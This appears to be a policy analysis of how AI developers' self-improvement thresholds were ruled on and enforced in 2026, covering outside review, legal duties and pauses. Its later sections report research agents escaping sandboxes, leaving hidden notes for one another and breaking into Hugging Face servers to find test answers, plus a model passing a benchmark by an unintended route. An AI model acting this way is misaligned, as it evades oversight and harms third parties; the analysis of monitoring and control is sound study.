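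Small chances of error also add up. If each ruling that a model is below the threshold has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten rulings is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). The errors probably aren't independent, since a company tends to use the same tests and people each time. That lowers the chance of at least one mistake but raises the chance of several in a row.

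### The rulings so far

The three developers' rulings in 2026 moved from "not reached" to "reached" within a few months, except at Google.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below Anthropic's old threshold for automating entry-level research |
| March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Below OpenAI's High level |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Below Anthropic's new threshold |
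| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Not placed at High |
| Autumn | Gemini 4 Argon | Neither of Google's research levels reached |
| 10 November | No single model | Anthropic's threshold met, based on expected progress |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |

OpenAI's models were helping to build their successors well before any of them reached High, the threshold at which a model is worth as much as a good engineer. Towards AI's *GPT-5.4 and the Arrival of AI Self-Improvement?* notes that OpenAI had described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", because early versions helped to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its evaluations. OpenAI still ruled that the later GPT-5.4 Thinking was below High.

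OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" at the High level, which leaves open whether another model had already reached that level inside the company. OpenAI was using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before its release, so it had at least one model with this ability before it publicly declared the threshold reached. For a research threshold, the date when researchers began using the model matters more than the launch date, and developers should publish both.

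Mowshowitz was not surprised that the model had reached High, and he gave OpenAI credit for admitting it "rather than dodging". But he did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough "if it mattered most".

Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4.6 mainly on staff opinion. According to the system card, the model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on software and tools.

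Even if those employees were a random sample, a unanimous answer from 16 people would be compatible with about 17 percent of the staff disagreeing. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but the employees would still share an employer and a financial interest in the result. The 16 employees were also predicting what three months of work could achieve, which is harder than describing how they use a model now.

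Staff opinion still has some value because researchers notice weaknesses that tests miss. It would be more useful if Anthropic recorded each person's predictions and checked them three months later. After a few rounds, the company would know whose judgement to trust and whether its staff tend to underestimate new models.

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Benchmark scores had risen faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI's help with research. Its conclusion therefore depended on its judgment of what caused the gains, which is one of the hardest things for outsiders to check.

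The November ruling was a forecast, so it does not identify a particular model, such as Fable 5.2, as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic could make the forecast easier to check by publishing what rate of progress it expects, and by what date.

Google's ruling that Gemini 4 Argon could not replace a research team is more informative than its ruling on the acceleration level. Google can test in advance whether a model could replace a team, but the acceleration level depends on past use, so a new model will almost always be below it at launch.

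### Who checks from outside

Among outside groups, METR has done the most to check models' research ability, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It cannot overrule either company, and Anthropic limited what METR could publish about its work there.

Government institutes have concentrated on dangers other than self-improvement. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped test for biological risk and cyberattacks, and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested for cyberattacks. Private organisations contributed to both kinds of testing, and Apollo Research looked for sandbagging. No outside evaluator tested self-improvement, which led to the complaint that OpenAI was certifying its own compliance with a threshold that could stop its main business.

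One reason for the gap may be that governments know far more about weapons than about how to run an AI laboratory. Evidence about research is also the information AI companies most want to hide from one another. A biology test reveals little about how a developer trains its models, but a record of which AI-generated ideas improved training would be very useful to a competitor.

Outside testing has since expanded, but mostly in areas related to this threshold rather than on the threshold itself. For GPT-6 Astra, the UK institute and Apollo Research evaluated alignment, and the institute also studied how well people could monitor the model. The security company Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. For self-improvement, OpenAI describes only its own tests. The independent assessments that OpenAI announced in November cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These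 matter a great deal once a model is doing AI research, but they don't measure whether it is as useful as a mid-career engineer.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's framework requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. A model is highly capable only if it could take over the research of large, leading teams, or speed it up enormously, in fields where rapid advances might endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Outside review is therefore compulsory only after Anthropic has accepted that a model is extremely powerful. It isn't required when Anthropic decides that a model is just below the threshold, although that is the decision that most needs a second opinion.

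A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The check could reveal that the company skipped an assessment, but not that it drew the wrong conclusion from one.

Anthropic says it doesn't require broader reviews because no well-established organisations exist to carry them out. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, and that until then the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Later in the year, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and showed that an outside group could examine internal records and interview staff, which weakens the company's argument. But one group with a few available people can't do this for every new model at every company.

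A developer could get more from existing reviewers by asking them to judge for themselves whether a model has reached the threshold. It would give them the same evidence its leadership will use, and they would write down their ruling before learning the company's. The company could then publish both rulings and keep the evidence secret. Readers would at least find out about disagreements, which they can't do if a reviewer only comments on a finished report.

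### Disagreement inside the company and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can sometimes check a ruling better than outsiders, because they use the models every day. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have its regular level of clearance, and has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the framework. These arrangements help only if employees believe they can disagree safely. Outside evaluators also depend on employees feeling safe to disagree, since they learn much of what they know from them.

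In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about this. The Associated Press reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

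The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who shares its secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to a safety evaluator. But firing people whose work includes contact with an evaluator may make their colleagues more cautious, whatever the company intended. The evaluator might then hear fewer doubts about a model and mistake the colleagues' caution for agreement.

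The following month, OpenAI announced the new assessments internally, with METR among the assessors. For such work, a developer and its evaluators should agree in writing on what employees may discuss and how an employee can ask about a doubtful case before speaking. Evaluators should also be able to interview staff without managers present and to report publicly if the company refuses. If employees learn the limits only when someone loses a job, most will say much less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator may never hear evidence that would have changed the ruling.

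## Deciding what crossing the threshold stops

A finding that a model has reached the ML R&D threshold has an effect only if the framework specifies which activity must wait. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic specify different activities. If a model doubled the pace of AI progress, only Google's framework would automatically require an activity to wait.

### What each framework requires

The only safeguards OpenAI lists for self-improvement at the High level are security controls, such as limits on access to the model's weights. A model at the High level for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment and against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The difference is odd, because a misaligned model that is good at AI research would do its damage inside the company. OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the framework by suggesting that a report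 on misalignment safeguards be required for any model at High or Critical in any category.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This clause requires only a written specification, but another passage requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, so OpenAI must also meet the standard it writes. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks while the 2025 text was still in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of that text dates to 2023.

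OpenAI's handling of Astra also shows how it interprets the word "halt". When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in August, it paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This partial pause is reasonable for a model that might break into other computers, because isolating the model removes much of the danger. It would be a poor response to Critical self-improvement, because a model in a perfectly secure environment can still design better training methods for the company to use.

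This halt clause may soon matter in practice. OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement as fully automated AI research and development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI is therefore working towards something close to the capability that would trigger the clause.

For a model at either of its research levels, Google requires the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, to be acceptable. Google must support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that a specified use of the model is safe enough. Both requirements apply to external deployment and to high-risk internal deployment, but not to further development. Google defines high-risk internal deployment as use by its employees that could enable severe harm, and gives automating ML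 R&D as an example.

The other condition is security for the model weights, with no exception for further development. Google recommends level 3 of the security scale from the research organisation RAND for models that have accelerated progress, and level 4 for models that can replace a research team. However, Google can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches other companies' security for similar models.

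The exemption for further development lets Google keep training a successor. But if the current model designs the experiments and writes the training code, Google is automating ML research, which counts as a high-risk internal deployment. On a strict reading, people would have to continue the training without the model's help until Google accepted the risk. Google does not say how much of the research a model has to do to count as automating it, so a team whose model writes half its code could argue that the rule does not apply.

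Anthropic's policy no longer requires a halt when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and its Risk Reports describe any gap between its own safeguards and its recommendations. If its leadership accepts the reasoning, external deployment, internal deployment and training can all continue. Anthropic's list of versions, updated on 2 December 2026, still gives the July text as current, so the company had not rewritten the policy by then, even though it decided in November that it had met the threshold.

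That ruling had some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. But the ruling left the company with no particular model to hold back. Zinner points out that the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the ruling, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month, Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary.

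### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer's researchers have used its newest model every day for six months. The company's AI progress is now twice as fast as its best earlier rate, mainly because of the model. People still choose the research directions, and the best of them are better researchers than the model.

| Framework | Level reached | External deployment | Internal deployment | Training |
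|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Allowed with High-standard security | Allowed with the same security | Allowed with the same security |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Waits until Google accepts the residual risk | Automated ML research waits; low-risk uses continue | Allowed with adequate security |
| Anthropic | Its only research threshold | Leadership decides and explains the risk | Leadership decides and explains the risk | Leadership decides and explains the risk |

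Under OpenAI's framework, the model is at High, because doubling overall progress probably takes far more than giving each researcher one good assistant. It is well below Critical, which requires five times the 2024 pace or a superhuman research scientist. The company could speed up from twice the old pace to more than four times without changing anything in the first row. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* predicts that a company at five times the old pace would soon reach ten or twenty times, so the halt might apply only when little time was left to use it.

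Google's framework is the strictest for this model, assuming Google counts a doubling as "substantially" faster. But a model reaches the acceleration level only after it has sped up AI development, so the halt would come after six months of the use it is meant to control. Google would have to withdraw a tool its researchers had come to depend on, and would lose much of the extra speed. This is harder than delaying a tool's introduction, and managers would be under great pressure to find the residual risk acceptable. A developer can reduce that pressure by requiring the safety case before a model's first use in research.

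Now suppose the model makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's framework becomes the strictest, because it halts development, including training. Google would still allow further development, perhaps with stronger security. Anthropic's leadership would still make the decision, but it would have to explain much greater risks.

The frameworks can therefore be ranked by strictness only for a specific capability and activity. Anyone drafting a framework should fill in a table like this for several imagined models. If a cell is empty or says only "appropriate safeguards", the company has postponed that decision until it will be hardest to make.

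### When the danger is inside the company

Halting external deployment does little to reduce a danger that comes from the developer's own use of a model. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. If those days are comparable, agents were doing three-quarters of the work. Keeping the next model from customers would not change that share.

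A halt on release can prevent most of a model's acceleration of the industry without slowing the developer that built it. Suppose five developers each make one unit of progress a year, and one of them builds a model that doubles the speed of anyone who uses it. If it releases the model, the five together make ten units a year. If it keeps the model to itself, it makes two units and the others make one each, for a total of six. The halt prevents four of the five extra units, but the developer with the model still moves at twice its old speed. After a year, it leads the others by one unit, which is a full year of progress at the old speed.

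The halt also leaves the other dangers largely in place. A misaligned model can still tamper with training code, data and tests, because that work happens inside the company. The weights can still be stolen, although there may be fewer copies to steal if the developer does not run the model in data centres around the world.

Stopping release can even speed up internal research, because a developer that doesn't serve a new model to customers can use the spare chips for research. If this gives it 50 percent more computing power for experiments, the formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight implies that research goes about 1.22 times as fast (1.5^0.5). The real gain could be smaller, because customers will keep using older models. A developer that halts release because of its ML R&D threshold should say what it will do with the spare chips.

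Companies have started to acknowledge the problem. OpenAI wrote in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as models become more capable. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October says that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). By early December, neither company had added a limit on its own pace to its framework.

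Other industries have long had rules for dangerous internal work. Laboratories that study lethal pathogens, for example, restrict who may enter and what they may do there, whether or not the laboratory sells a product.

A halt on internal deployment can exempt the model's work on safety. When OpenAI moved its paused work with Astra into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment. In July, it had already paused its own staff's access to a model that had taken unwanted actions during long tasks, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

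Safety and capability work overlap, so limits on what a model may do, and how much of it, are easier to check than limits on the purpose of the work. For example, a framework could forbid a model from changing a successor's training code or data without human review, and could cap the computing power that AI agents use for capability experiments. An auditor can verify a cap from usage records without deciding what a researcher was trying to achieve.

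### Reasons to stop release anyway

A halt on release is still useful. In the example with five developers, it prevented four of them from speeding up. Some of those four might have much weaker safeguards than the developer that built the model, and withdrawing the model later would not undo any improvements they had already made to their own systems with it.

Outsiders can also see whether a company has stopped selling a model, but only the company knows how many copies are running experiments for its researchers. A rival is more likely to slow down in response to a halt it can observe, and governments that want to negotiate a broader slowdown can verify such a halt.

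A company loses money while deployment is paused, which gives it a reason to finish its safeguards. If it can still use the model internally, though, it may value the resulting research more than the lost sales. The incentive works best when the pause also limits internal use.

The main drawback is that the public will know much less about what the most capable models can do if those models stay inside their companies for a year. Developers usually publish their test results and rulings when they release a model, and wider use reveals failures that testers miss. OpenAI learned this from the model it withdrew in July, which failed in ways its tests had not captured. The developer should therefore publish a report on any unreleased model its researchers use, on the same schedule as for a released one.

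When a model crosses an ML R&D threshold, it makes most sense to restrict its use in developing its successors before deciding whether to release it. Companies are likely to prefer the opposite order, because halting a release is good publicity and doesn't interrupt their research.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and that experts disagreed about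 the new policy as a whole.

The exception is based on marginal risk, the amount that one more model adds to the existing danger. This reasoning makes some sense for biological weapons, because refusing to provide dangerous instructions does less good if anyone can already get them from a rival's model.

The argument is much weaker for AI research. A rival's misaligned model does not make a developer's own model any less likely to sabotage its successor, so the two dangers add up. Two companies that have each doubled the pace of their research also give society less time to prepare than one would. The condition about proof is hard to meet too, because the most important use of such a model happens inside the rival company, where OpenAI can't see it.

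Google's framework partly separates misuse from research ability in how it treats other companies' models. When Google decides whether its protections against misuse are good enough, it may consider what similar models from other companies can do and how well protected they are. For research ability, the factors it names are the model's own tendencies, its record of incidents and the strength of the safeguards. There, Google considers other companies only when it sets the level of security. For models that can replace a research team, it says the whole field must adopt the level it recommends.

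Reasoning about marginal risk can also lead developers to a collectively bad result. Suppose each of five developers adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of ten. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped alone, the others would still add eight. If all five treat that as a reason to continue, nobody stops, although all of them might prefer that everyone did.

Kahn reported in September 2026 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped AI development would slow down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower improvement that same month. An exception for rivals helps each company justify not being the first to stop. A more useful clause would also commit the developer to stop if named competitors make the same promise and let outsiders check that they keep it.

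### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment to pause. It described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risk acceptable. One version of the policy had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling, meaning the training of larger models. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, however, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the risk.

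Version 3.0 ended the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

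It also pointed to politics. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic's last reason was that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. It cited RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had called the standard "currently not possible" and thought meeting it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would go against the policy's intent.

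This last reason is the most persuasive, because if no company can meet a condition alone, a promise to pause until it is met could mean stopping indefinitely while competitors continue. But a critic can reply that the commitment was made for exactly this case, since an if-then rule that applies only when the safeguards are feasible does not restrain a company much.

Ambiguous evidence is a weaker reason for making the consequences of crossing a threshold milder, and is not enough by itself. It does support acting once a company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic says it did when it adopted stronger safeguards for biology in May 2025.

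Anthropic's own account also contains evidence in favor of strict commitments. The company says its old policy made important safeguards a requirement for launching models, which pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons. It has replaced that requirement with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic will grade its progress in public, and the embarrassment of a bad grade may motivate people, but missing a goal does not stop a launch.

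Anthropic kept a narrower promise in Version 3.0, which committed it to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its current text still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A leader can slow down without letting a less careful developer overtake it, at least until its lead is gone. But the condition is hard to apply when two companies are nearly tied. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each company could reasonably deny that it leads.

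The criticism grew sharper after Anthropic declared its threshold met. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter. Techkoll reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, also condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

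Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one. This weakens the claim that the company would never stop without a binding promise. The old promise would still matter, because a company that pauses voluntarily chooses how much to pause and when to resume.

GovAI's assessment of version 3.0 recommended more board approval and outside review, and that recommendation matters more now that the pause commitment is gone. Under the old policy, Anthropic was to halt if its safeguards were inadequate, unless it used its exception concerning rivals. Now it decides whether to proceed by judging the quality of a written argument that it also writes.

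### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a developer keep its safety commitments. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk.

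The duty to comply applies to whatever the developer has put in its legal framework. OpenAI's framework under the California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its ML R&D threshold, with the High and Critical levels, is in the separate Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. It treats self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control of a model, and does not include the Preparedness Framework's rule that halts development when progress is five times as fast. If OpenAI ignored that rule, it would not obviously violate its duty to comply, although regulators might argue that it had misled the public about how it manages risk.

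Anthropic similarly meets these legal requirements through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. To tell whether a threshold is legally binding, a reader therefore first needs to know which document the company has designated to meet the requirements.

OpenAI's legal framework covers models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal use that creates a risk of models circumventing oversight. This addresses part of the danger from a misaligned researcher. It doesn't address acceleration, because the framework defines severe harm partly by events such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Doubling the speed of research for a year is not such an incident, even if it makes later ones more likely.

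A company can also change its framework. California law requires it to publish a significant change and the reason for it within 30 days, but does not forbid raising a threshold that a model is about to cross.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It does not set its own ML R&D threshold, so it too relies on what developers write in their frameworks.

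The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, contains the strongest stopping rule of the three. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, so the rule covers training as well as release. Each signatory defines what is acceptable but must justify the definition to regulators. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

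A company can comply with these laws and still be unsafe. METR (2025) published a model framework for companies to adapt, based mainly on the European code and partly on the California law. It warned that it did not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and would not recommend it if regulation did not require such a document.

European law is least certain about models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may also fall outside the rules. Regulators could argue that a model that helps build a commercial product is part of providing that product. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that the Commission has asked both companies how they contain and test their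 models, and that some lawyers think the research exemption protects this work. If those lawyers are right, a developer that responds to its ML R&D threshold by cancelling a model's release, while its researchers keep using the model, could have fewer legal duties than one that sells it.

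## Pauses carried out in 2026 and how they ended

So far, no pause on record was required by an ML R&D threshold. The closest case was Anthropic's. Twenty days after ruling that it had met its threshold, it held back new models and delayed training on 30 November 2026. Those measures were voluntary, and the training delay was still in effect in early December. The pauses that have ended had other causes, which were skill at cyberattacks, a security incident and poor results on alignment tests. They are still the best evidence of how a pause works in practice, because a company that stops a training run has to decide when to restart it, whatever the reason for stopping.

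| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | What ended it | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's strongest models running code or using internet tools in research clusters, from July | Hugging Face incident | Incident responders, reporting to executives | Case-by-case restarts under stricter controls | Posts from 21 July, technical report on 26 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, no person named | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Announcement on 18 August, after the pause |
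| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | OpenAI, no person named | Each task restarted once it met the rules | Announcement the day after the ruling |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The incident and Astra's abilities | OpenAI, no person named | New safety and security requirements in place | Hold announced on 18 August, restart on 1 September |
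| Astra's release, until 3 September | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber capability | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership judged the safeguards sufficient | System card |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's release, planned for October | Failed alignment tests | OpenAI; its safety chief gave the reasons | Nothing; a later model came out instead | Press interview |
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April | Leap in hacking ability | Anthropic | Release of Fable 5 with extra safeguards in June | The restriction and the reason for it |

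### A restart that came too early

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model from affecting other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents running on these models began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet.

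OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline after finding that someone or something had gained administrator access to it.

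OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers.

This first pause lasted about two days and failed within a day of ending. The unwritten condition for resuming was that the agents could no longer use the known flaws. That would have been enough for an ordinary software bug, but the agents kept searching for new routes whenever they got stuck on a task, and nobody had to show that this behaviour had changed. The leaders handling the outage did not yet understand what the agents' notes to one another meant. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

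### Stopping the research workloads

OpenAI found the agents through a security alert on 19 July, and by the next day it had linked them to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. It blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outbound network access from the sandboxes. OpenAI said in August that it had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

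That last step is the closest any of these cases came to the halt on internal deployment that an ML R&D threshold would call for, since a model that can't run code can't do much AI research. It shows that a large developer can impose such a halt quickly. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload (a training run, test or other computing job) separately. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

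The model responsible for most of the attack was an internal research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used its family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. A company with many copies of a model may believe it has stopped using them all before it has.

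ExploitGym was back in use by September, with OpenAI testing Astra on an updated version. This version stays offline throughout and doesn't let the agents install packages, which removes the route they had used to escape.

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

After the incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend monitoring to more of the work. OpenAI announced the pause only after it ended, but Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

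*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Earlier in July, OpenAI had suspended its own staff's access to a model, which halted use rather than training.

Training resumed on a smaller scale and with closer monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, whereas on 27 June it was on whoever wanted to pause, and the run continued.

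The July attack took days, though a fast agent can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI ran its current monitors on records of the attack and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

With a fixed number of chips, the monitoring's overhead of about 20 percent leaves about 83 percent of computing power (1 ÷ 1.2) for the work itself. This overhead continues beyond the pause. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment, and reported "great cost" and delays to its research without giving a total.

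The pause probably cost OpenAI little progress. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, stopping all progress for two weeks would lose about half a point (14 × 2 ÷ 52). The actual loss may have been smaller, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training and continued other research, or larger if restarting took extra time. A half-point loss is far too small for anyone to detect in later benchmark scores, so they can't be used to confirm such a short pause.

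### The ruling of 7 August and the largest run

While OpenAI was still tightening its research systems, tests of Astra showed large gains in programming and cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day but did not say which person or committee had reached it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

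The ruling paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. A team could restart a task once it had moved the work to an environment that met them. These moves were slow, and a significant number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August. But the requirements were reasonably clear, and a team could meet them without waiting for the rest of the company.

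OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on hold after smaller training had resumed. On 18 August, the company said it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It repeated this on 26 August. It restarted the run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

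The largest run has therefore resumed. Outsiders can't tell how much evidence of alignment was enough, because OpenAI described the kind of evidence it wanted but gave no score or other cutoff that the model had to meet. They also can't tell from the announcement whether the run barely met the requirements or easily exceeded them.

On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, although it had already restarted its biggest run. It probably chose this order because securing even a small experiment takes engineers' time, so they dealt with the most valuable work first. The number of paused workloads is therefore a poor measure of how much of a company's training has stopped.

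### The Critical ruling and Astra's release

On 1 September, OpenAI ruled that Astra had reached the Critical level. This means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. The score overstated its ability, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

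The strongest evidence came from experts who gave Astra a goal and then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official version, which took Astra another 12 hours. Astra also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

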